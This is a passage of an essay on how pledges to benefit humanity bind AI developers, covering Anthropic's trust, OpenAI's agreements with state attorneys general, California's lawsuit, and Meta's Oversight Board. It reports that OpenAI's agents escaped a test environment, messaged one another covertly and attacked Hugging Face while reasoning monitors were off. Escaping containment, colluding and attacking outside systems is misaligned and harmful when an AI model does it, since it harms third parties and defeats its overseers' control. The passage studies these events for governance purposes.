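The trust's power is to choose directors, who have the same open-ended duty to balance as the others. That power also has an effect only if the trust uses it. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post by loops (2026), described the board as of 7 October. One of the trust's four directors had resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, able to break a tie. So for several months, the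 trust had the right to choose a majority of the board but had chosen only half.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders leave, and thinks it looks designed more for good corporate governance than for AI safety. According to the filing's opening pages, the trust is there "to help ensure" that managers balance Anthropic's goals responsibly, which is a more modest aim than controlling the company.

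The filing is also unclear about who would decide to stop a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave that decision to the board. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

### The 2025 agreements with OpenAI

OpenAI's charitable status gave state officials a say in its restructuring. The company's first plan would have ended the charity's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, spent more than a year reviewing OpenAI's proposals, and the company changed its plan under pressure from both. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Jennings represents the charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all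 of humanity".

Both officials let the new plan go ahead on similar conditions. Bonta said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritised safety (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The details are in a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI on 27 October.

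| Clause | What OpenAI agreed to | What the clause leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The PBC will have the same mission as the charity | What counts as a benefit to all of humanity |
| 8 | On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission | Which issues concern safety and security |
| 9–11 | A committee of the charity can require precautions, including halting a release | When the committee should do so |
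| 17 | The PBC will publish reports at least annually that demonstrate progress towards the mission | How to measure progress |
| 19 | The charity will give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the PBC's control or mission | Which changes the attorney general should oppose |

Clause 8 departs furthest from ordinary PBC law, because it removes the duty to balance. A director deciding whether a model is safe to release may not count the money that shareholders would lose from a delay. But the director could still justify the release that shareholders want by its benefit to humanity, arguing that a rival will otherwise reach AGI first and handle it worse, or that sick people need the model's help with medical research.

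The effect of clause 8 also depends on what counts as a safety issue. Suppose OpenAI plans a product that would replace a million office workers within a year. The directors must ignore profit if they treat this as a safety issue, but they may weigh profit against the harm to the workers if they treat it as an ordinary business decision. The memorandum does not settle which is correct, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, reports that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase.

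Sources disagree about whether the mission mentions safety. Fortune (2026) traced how OpenAI's description of its mission had changed in successive filings. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar, told the magazine that neither the Foundation's mission nor the PBC's now referred to safety explicitly, so it would be hard to hold their boards accountable for it. On this reading, directors must decide safety questions based only on a mission that does not mention safety. But Jennings's office described the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. That description and clause 8 would give a court good reason to reject a reading that left safety out.

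The Safety and Security Committee has more definite powers. It belongs to the charity's board, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the PBC. A contract between the charity and the PBC must give the committee an effective right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can stop a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds, so meeting them gives less assurance of approval than meeting the FCC's percentages once did. If the committee does not intervene, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether to release a model.

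Clause 4 adds some content by requiring the PBC to publish OpenAI's charter, a 2018 document describing how OpenAI will pursue its mission. The charter promises that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The suggested trigger is a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. This is unusually concrete for a pledge to humanity, because an outsider can imagine a clear breach. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival's values were compatible and how close the rival was to building AGI.

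The memorandum makes enforcement easier. Senior members of the PBC must be available to meet with Bonta's office every quarter, and the charity must pay for experts to help him review major changes. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither party can end the agreement alone. Members of the public are not parties to the memorandum, so it gives them no right to sue.

Some protections last only while the charity holds the special stock that lets it appoint the PBC's directors. The charity's board may give up that stock, though this would presumably count as a change of control and require notice. Only the charity can appoint the PBC's directors, but Not For Private Gain noted soon after the restructuring that others can also remove them.

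### The first year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed twenty commitments in the California and Delaware agreements. It found OpenAI compliant on five, mostly ones anyone could check, such as keeping its headquarters in California and leaving the charter on its website. It presumed compliance on eight more because it had no public evidence either way. It rated three potentially noncompliant, including clause 8. Of the other four, it rated one partly met and one uncertain, and two were not yet due.

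The best evidence that the committee uses its powers comes from Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said it had met no resistance. This is evidence that a proposed release could fail the committee's review. But he did not publicly identify the models or their problems, so nobody can use the two decisions as precedents.

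The committee's role in OpenAI's most serious safety failure is unknown. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. The committee has authority to oversee development decisions like these, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about them.

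*Not For Private Gain* doubts that a committee of part-time directors can supervise such work, and found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. Clause 13 of the memorandum requires the PBC to supply the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, and lets the Foundation's board settle any disagreement, so the Foundation is partly responsible for any shortage. The clause does not mention the committee's staff, so *OpenAI Report Card*, an outside assessment from October 2026, overstates the memorandum when it says that the Foundation must staff the committee properly.

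The report card also repeats a charge that OpenAI has dissolved its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI makes more detailed promises in its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy on when models are safe to release. It commits there to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of certain dangerous capabilities. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second, narrower document to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and with European rules. The second document omits that commitment and mostly covers models that OpenAI releases, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models it uses internally. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 only for breaking promises in the second document, which gives it a reason to promise less there. However, it has also urged California's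 governor to strengthen the law with shutdown controls and independent audits.

OpenAI met one clear deadline in the memorandum, which gave it a year to appoint a second director who would sit only on the charity's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September, about six weeks early. He may attend meetings of the PBC's board but cannot vote. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, thinks the settlement is stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals, but she told Stokel-Walker that for directors with seats on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

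The memorandum also requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent, but it lets the PBC's board decide who qualifies. Not For Private Gain objects that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. A customer's interest differs from a shareholder's, but a customer may want cheap, capable models soon, and that could affect a director's vote on whether to delay a model.

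The first annual report on the mission seems not to have appeared by early December 2026. On the most natural reading of "at least annually", it was due in late October, a year after the restructuring. OpenAI could reply that the memorandum sets no date and that a report by the end of the year would be enough. Without the report, the public has few ways under the memorandum to learn what the committee has done. Not For Private Gain wants the report to include the contract that defines the committee's approval right. That contract would show, for example, whether OpenAI's work for the Pentagon counts as a safety issue.

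The Foundation's charitable giving is easier to measure. In March it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about 0.5 per cent of its nearly $200 billion stake in the PBC. Private foundations, which are charities under stricter tax rules, generally have to pay out about 5 per cent each year, which here would be about $10 billion. The Foundation is not subject to that rule, and the memorandum does not set another minimum.

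### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, had sued over its turn towards profit. His case reached trial in 2026 but ended in May because he had brought it too late, so the court never decided what OpenAI's mission required or whether the company had abandoned it. The trial's most useful information was about other matters, including Kolter's account of the committee.

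Time limits on lawsuits work badly for a purpose as vague as OpenAI's, though they are fair to defendants, who should not have to answer for decisions after memories have faded. OpenAI went from a nonprofit to a company that capped investors' profits, and then to a PBC without such a cap. There was some argument for each step, so a donor who sued at the first might have struggled to prove any breach, but waiting until the change was obvious risked missing the deadline.

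### California's suit

In November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of misleading and endangering the public. It alleges that OpenAI promised strict control over its experiments while testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it failed to follow its own policies. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

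The two laws cited at the head of the complaint concern unfair competition and public nuisance, and neither requires the state to define a benefit to humanity. Under the unfair competition law, Bonta can compare what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards with what it did. Under the public nuisance law, he can argue that its experiments endanger people who use the internet. He filed the case in the court that the memorandum names for disputes, but did not cite the charity statute the memorandum is based on. The laws he chose were probably easier to use, because a judge can more easily decide whether monitors were running than whether a series of experiments served humanity.

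Before the suit, OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot". On 18 August it announced that it would adopt new safeguards, revise its Preparedness Framework and slow its training in the meantime. It also said the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation. In these statements OpenAI accepted that its safeguards needed work, but it did not answer the accusation that it had misled people about them.

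Bonta also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. The company had agreed in clause 18 of the memorandum to give his office timely information about its operations. If his account is right, he did not get the information he needed about the incident, despite regular meetings and that promise.

### Whether the structures differ in practice

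Lévesque examined whether these legal forms affect what the companies do. She observes that all three companies start from the idea that AI matters too much to leave to ordinary corporate incentives. She concludes that they nevertheless resolve any conflict "in favor of financial interest", because AI is so expensive that each has to keep investors willing to fund it. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

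The pressure is real, but her conclusion is too sweeping. OpenAI's committee delayed models at least twice, and a delay usually costs money. Nobody outside the company knows how much these delays cost, so they don't prove that it would put its mission first if more money were at stake. Comparing three companies also can't separate the effect of their legal form from the effects of their founders, investors and products.

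The legal forms differ in who can demand something from the company. OpenAI needed two attorneys general to accept its restructuring, and they used this leverage to keep the safety committee under the charity's control. Anthropic's founders and trustees designed their own arrangement and answered mainly to investors. When Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group in 2023, it did not have to show any official that the change would benefit humanity.

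## Applying the legal methods to a pledge to benefit humanity

A developer that has pledged to benefit humanity will sometimes have to choose between options that each help some people and put others at risk. Suppose a company has a new model that is much better than earlier ones at answering medical questions and finding flaws in software. During tests before release, copies of the model escape from their closed environment and break into another company's computers. Engineers patch the flaw that let them out. The company can release the model next week, or wait three months while it rebuilds the test environment and looks for other ways out.

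The facts resemble OpenAI's in July 2026, but the choice and the figures are made up. Say that three months of use would be worth $2 billion to the public, in time saved and illnesses caught early, and that the main danger is an attack causing $100 billion of damage. Waiting is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of the attack by more than

2 ÷ 100 = 2 percentage points.

If rebuilding the model cuts the risk from 4 per cent to 1, it saves an expected $3 billion and the company should wait. If it cuts the risk only from 2 per cent to 1, it saves an expected $1 billion and the company should release the model. Nobody can estimate such a risk to within one percentage point, so directors who cared only about humanity could still disagree about whether to wait. This calculation also ignores who gains and who loses.

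### The release decision under each method

One method is to look for the pledge's purpose, as judges did with the Communications Act. For OpenAI, an obvious source is *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), an essay on how it understands its mission. Altman and Pachocki wrote that AI "should be available to everyone to use as much as they need", which favours release. They also wrote that powerful systems "must remain safe, aligned with human intent, and subject to human control", which favours waiting, and a lawyer would point out that "must" is stronger than "should". They want an international organisation that could help the world slow AI development when necessary, but this does not settle whether one company should wait while its rivals carry on.

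Reading for purpose would exclude some bad reasons, such as releasing a model early to meet a sales target or delaying it to sell more of an older one. It would not settle whether to prioritize patients who need the model now or people whom an attack might harm later. This method also requires a reasonably stable text, and a company can replace an essay much more easily than Congress can replace a statute.

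A published policy could give the company's staff clearer instructions. It might forbid release after any escape until engineers have found the cause, repeated the attack against the repaired system, and let an outside team look for other ways out. The invented company would then have to wait, because it has only patched one flaw. But a policy will not cover failures that nobody foresaw, and it needs regular revision.

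OpenAI has struggled to keep its Preparedness Framework up to date. It promised to review the framework at least once a year and to update it before any model reached a critical level of capability. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported that the framework had not changed since April 2025, although OpenAI had by then classed a model called Astra as having critical cybersecurity capabilities. The company was choosing Astra's safeguards as it went along.

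A numerical guideline would be easier to check. Suppose staff may approve a release if the model does not escape once in 3,000 monitored test runs. If each run has the same independent chance *p* of an escape, the chance of seeing none is

(1 − *p*)^3,000,

which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.1 per cent. A clean result is therefore good evidence that the model escapes in fewer than one run in 1,000. But if customers start a million runs a day, a rate just below that would still mean almost 1,000 escapes daily.

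The calculation also assumes that the runs do not affect each other. In OpenAI's tests, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A threshold like this can still help staff decide which models need closer scrutiny, as the FCC's percentages did for stations. The hypothetical model has already escaped, so its case would go to the board. The guideline would not help the directors weigh the damage from another escape against the benefits of release.

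Because the risks are so uncertain, an outside reviewer might leave the choice to the directors and check only how they made it, much as English courts do with school trustees. The reviewer would ask whether the directors had read the incident report, considered a limited release to hospitals, and had any financial interest in an early launch. OpenAI has acknowledged that the systems it uses to monitor its models' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the July attack. A reviewer could send back a decision that directors made without the information such monitoring provides. If the directors had that information and decided carefully, the reviewer would have to accept either option, even if it turned out to be a mistake.

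Alternatively, the company could ask outside experts to agree on some examples in advance. They might agree that a developer should hold back a model that can help design a pathogen if thieves are about to steal it, but should not hold back a medical model because of a leak from the developer's payroll system. The break-in seems closer to the stolen model, because the ability that made the escape dangerous is part of what the company wants to sell. Someone who favoured release could answer that the tests had weaker safeguards than customers would face. As with churchyards and crematoria, the result depends on which similarity counts.

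### Why secret decisions cannot become precedent

Precedent requires earlier decisions that people can read. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay, but he did not publicly explain why. Suppose the committee asked for one of those delays because a model had escaped from a test, and the committee wanted two months without another escape. That decision would be a strong argument for waiting in the invented case. If the committee was only waiting for a late laboratory report, its decision would be irrelevant to that case. Outsiders who know only that the committee asked for a delay cannot tell which reason it had.

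Committee members could follow their own reasons privately, but new members would have to rely on their colleagues' memories, and outsiders could not object if the committee treated a similar model more leniently because a large customer was waiting. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee used its powers. That would help outsiders see whether the committee was active, but it would not guide later decisions unless OpenAI also gave the reasons.

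A useful record could fit on two pages. These entries assume that the invented company decides to wait.

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Options | Release now, release to hospitals only, or wait up to three months |
| Main facts | Test copies escaped and entered another company's computers; engineers have patched one flaw |
| Earlier decisions | The board released a model after an escape last year, but that model could not attack other systems |
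| Cost of waiting | Estimated benefits lost, and who would lose them |
| Reasons | The company cannot yet rule out another way out, and hospitals can keep using the older model |
| Conditions for release | Two outside teams try and fail to escape from the rebuilt environment |
| Votes and conflicts | Five to one; one director abstained because her firm is a customer |
| Follow-up | After six months, the company reports what the teams found and what the delay cost |

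The follow-up is included because the FCC preferred owner-managed stations for 28 years without checking how they turned out. The company could withhold technical details until it had fixed the flaw, so that attackers could not use them. It would also have to publish its decisions to release models, because a record of delays alone would omit every case in which the board had accepted a risk.

### Meta's Oversight Board

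Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has already tried to build case law from its own vague values. In 2018 it announced an Oversight Board to review its decisions about users' posts, and the Board took its first cases in late 2020. Under the charter of the Oversight Board (2023), members judge whether Meta's decisions were consistent with its content rules and values. The charter puts free expression first but requires that it be balanced against authenticity, safety, privacy and dignity, and gives these no fixed weights.

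The charter includes much of what is needed for a system of precedent. The Board must publish its decisions with reasons and treat earlier ones as "highly persuasive" in similar cases. Meta must carry out a ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law. Meta does not have to follow the Board's wider recommendations, but it must respond to them publicly.

Some of the resulting case law is useful. During the 2022 protests in Iran, people posted a slogan that can mean "death to Khamenei", then the country's supreme leader. The Board decided that the slogan was political rhetoric meaning "down with Khamenei", not a threat, and it has taken a similar view of figurative language in other political posts, including a Russian poem. Meta then allowed the slogan in the context of the protests. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* reports that Instagram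 posts containing it rose by 29 per cent across the accounts measured. Meta's values alone could not have settled the question, but moderators can now use the decision as an example when they deal with the next protest.

The Board decides very few cases. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025) reports 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions in a year, or about 8,600 appeals for each decision. In 31 of the 65, Meta had already reversed its decision after the Board selected the case. A study published by the Cato Institute found that the Board corrected only a tiny fraction of Meta's errors. A developer releases only a few major AI models a year, so a board that reviewed them would have much less trouble with volume, but its case law would grow slowly.

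Meta's compliance with the recommendations is harder to judge because Meta and the Board publish similar percentages but count different things, as Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* shows.

| Source | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board, August 2025 | 74% of 317 | Recommendations that Meta has implemented, is working on, or says it already follows |
| Oversight Board, December 2025 | 75% of more than 300 | Recommendations described as implemented |
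| Meta, 2026 | 80% of 326 | Recommendations that Meta will implement or is considering whether it can |

The Board's figure of 75 per cent probably uses the same broad definition as the 74 per cent it reported a few months earlier. In an appendix for the second half of 2025, Meta listed 89 recommendations, of which 21 were complete, 49 were in progress and 17 were long-term. The list apparently omits many that Meta had closed earlier, so 21 out of 89 is not an overall completion rate either. An AI developer that reported "progress" on its pledge could combine finished work with vague intentions in the same way.

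The legal scholar Evelyn Douek makes a more basic criticism in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (2024). Douek credits the Board with real independence and some worthwhile reforms, but finds its reasoning thin. The Board borrows a test from international human rights law, under which a restriction on speech must be clear, have a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. That test was designed for governments, which can imprison people but do not have speech rights or a business to run. Douek complains that the Board rarely explains how the test should change for a company, and often justifies using the test by citing its own earlier decisions.

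She also thinks the Board avoids the hardest questions. In 2021 it upheld Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook but left Meta to decide whether the ban should be permanent. Helfer and Land (2023), in *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*, reply that the Board is closer to an international human rights tribunal than to the domestic courts with which critics compare it. That comparison is fairer, because such tribunals also depend on the cooperation of those they judge, but it does not excuse thinly reasoned decisions. A review board that returned every difficult release decision to the AI developer would produce little useful precedent.

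Meta can also change the rules that the Board interprets. In January 2025 it loosened its policy on hateful speech, dropping restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill, among other things. The announcement surprised the Board, according to Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that the Board responded with 17 recommendations, none of which could restore the old rules. The FCC had withdrawn its own guidance in much the same way, but it had to defend its reasons in court.

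### Legal methods for written AI principles

Researchers have begun to apply legal methods to the principles that developers use to train their models. In *Constitutional AI*, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. One early principle was to choose the response that was "less risky for humanity in the long run". *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model could take this as a reason to control people for the good of the species, even when doing so disadvantages the user.

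Researchers tested two ways to reduce disagreement over whether a chatbot's response complies with a rule. A panel of AI models judged compliance in 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. One method was to rewrite the rule, as an agency might clarify a statute. The other was to give the models instructions for interpreting the rule, similar to the canons that guide courts. Both significantly reduced disagreement.

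The method is most useful for finding gaps, because judges can agree on how to apply a bad rule as easily as a good one. Before any incident, a developer could ask a panel to apply its release policy to a hundred invented security failures, and then clarify the parts the judges disagreed on. It could also publish its reasons for the wording it chose. Legislatures leave records of their debates for later interpreters, but as He and colleagues note, the usual process for writing AI principles leaves nothing comparable.

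*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) instead describes an approach based on cases. Researchers start with a few example cases and ask experts which features matter. A language model then varies those features to produce more cases, which future models can reason from much as lawyers reason from precedent. The approach is attractive because people often agree about a particular case when they cannot agree on a general principle. For the release decision, the variations might include a model that escaped but attacked nobody, or one that hospitals already depended on.

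In a court case, each side has a reason to look for facts that hurt the other. Invented cases lack this check because nobody's money or health is at stake. The company could also choose experts who already share its outlook. Its collection of cases would be more convincing if critics could add to it and challenge the agreed answers.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes a wider field of research into designing AI systems around legal rules, principles and methods, as a supplement to other ways of making AI safe. Company decisions also need more than legal methods. A consistent interpretation of the pledge would not repair a test environment or give the directors an estimate of how likely another escape was.

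### How a company's pledge differs from a legal duty

A developer writes its own pledge and usually judges its own compliance. In 2025 OpenAI convened an outside commission, but asked it for advice on philanthropy, not on when to release models. The founder of a charity also chooses its purpose, but the law prevents the trustees from changing that purpose at will. A developer could accept a similar restraint by contract. Meta cannot amend the Oversight Board's charter without the approval of a majority of the Board's trustees and a majority of its members. But Meta kept control of its content rules, so a developer that wanted to bind itself would have to protect both its release policy and its reviewer from unilateral change.

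An AI developer does not need a licence, so no official can withdraw one, and an adverse review might have no consequences. But the FCC seldom took licences away either, and a smaller penalty that somebody is willing to impose may deter a company more than a larger one that is rarely used. A developer could promise in a contract not to release a model while a review was open, and the other party could ask a court to enforce the promise. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California already makes some of the company's commitments enforceable this way. The arrangement depends on finding a party willing to sue.

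The beneficiaries of a pledge to humanity live under many governments, and no legislature represents them all. Charity law has long accepted purposes that help people abroad, as it did with the Protestant missions in *Pemsel*. The Oversight Board puts at least one member from the relevant region on each panel in a standard case and invites public comments. The Board's arrangements give people some chance to be heard, but not a vote. A reviewer could reduce the difficulty by asking narrower questions, because people in different countries are more likely to agree that a model should not break into hospital computers than to agree on how to share the wealth it creates.

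Courts can overrule a bad precedent, but a developer cannot always undo a release. If it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it cannot retrieve the copies that others have made. The best response is to review such decisions beforehand and require stronger evidence for whichever option is harder to reverse. This does not always favour delay, because a patient may die while waiting for a diagnosis. The invented company could run the model on its own servers and withdraw it if something went wrong, which weakens the case for waiting, but withdrawing it would not undo an attack that had already happened.

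### Keeping an outside reviewer independent

Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take money back when it dislikes a decision, but it can decline to add more. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding and might end it after 2028. The next month, Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* announced that the Board would have enough to operate through 2028. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reported that the new funding was $13 million. According to Quartz (2026), Meta had transferred only part of the 2028 funds while the two discussed the Board's future, including possible work for other organisations.

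The law professor Kate Klonick told Platformer that this dependence makes members less willing to push back. Her suspicion is reasonable, but Carpenter and Moss's test for capture also requires evidence that the Board's decisions moved towards Meta's interests because of something Meta did. There is some evidence against her suspicion, since in September 2026, after the new funding, the Board called Meta's rules on AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*). A reviewer of AI models would be safer if it were paid several years in advance, preferably by more than one developer.

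A company can also weaken a reviewer by controlling the reviewer's access to evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, accepts no payment for its risk assessments. But METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR has assessed DeepSeek and Qwen models without the developers' involvement because anyone can download them, but it would need OpenAI's help to test an unreleased OpenAI model.

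Legal status alone does not guarantee that a reviewer gets the evidence it needs. Appeals Centre Europe reviews social media decisions under European Union law, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes in a year. Yet the centre says that in most cases about suspended accounts, platforms do not provide the content it needs for an independent review. The WLBT case suggests a remedy, because the court made the station show that it deserved renewal. Similarly, if an AI developer withheld its test logs, the reviewer could assume that the logs did not support release.

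A government reviewer could demand the logs, but might misuse its power. An official who disliked a model's answers about the president could keep a safety review open for months, as the FCC did with ABC's licences. The law could reduce this risk by requiring a review of every model above a published threshold, so that officials could not choose their targets. It could also limit the review to security and set a deadline. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether a missed deadline means automatic approval, which would reward a developer for stalling, or automatic refusal, which would let officials block a model by doing nothing.

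A private reviewer is less exposed to political pressure but more dependent on the developer. One compromise would let the private reviewer judge the release and give a state attorney general only the power to make the developer hand over evidence and publish the result. Neither the attorney general nor the president could order the reviewer to reach a particular conclusion. They could still threaten the developer in other ways, so the developer would also need access to a court.

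### The case for leaving the pledge vague

It may be better not to define a benefit to humanity. Legislatures can require specific measures, such as incident reports and secure test environments, and voters can replace legislators who choose badly. California's suit over the July attack, for example, does not depend on what OpenAI's mission means. The vague pledge might still lead a director to give up some profit where no law applies.

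Enforcement may also encourage companies to promise less, as OpenAI's document for SB 53 suggests. In that document, OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders, while its Preparedness Framework commits it to working with outside evaluators. If courts could punish a breach of the pledge, OpenAI's lawyers would have good reason to narrow the pledge too.

But specific laws will miss some important decisions. The July attack came from internal tests, which OpenAI's document for SB 53 largely leaves out. Legislators may take years to close such a gap, and the Radio Act of 1912 shows how quickly a precise law can become unsuitable. He and colleagues accept that open-ended rules can be useful for this reason, but argue that their value depends on institutions that can guard against misinterpretation. AI developers have adopted open-ended wording with few such institutions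 in place.

A developer could keep the pledge broad and bind itself only to publish its reasons for every major release or delay. It would not have to decide in advance how much risk justifies a three-month delay, and anyone could check whether it had published its reasons. But it could still comply by publishing vague explanations, so the commitment would need to specify the facts and alternatives each explanation must cover.
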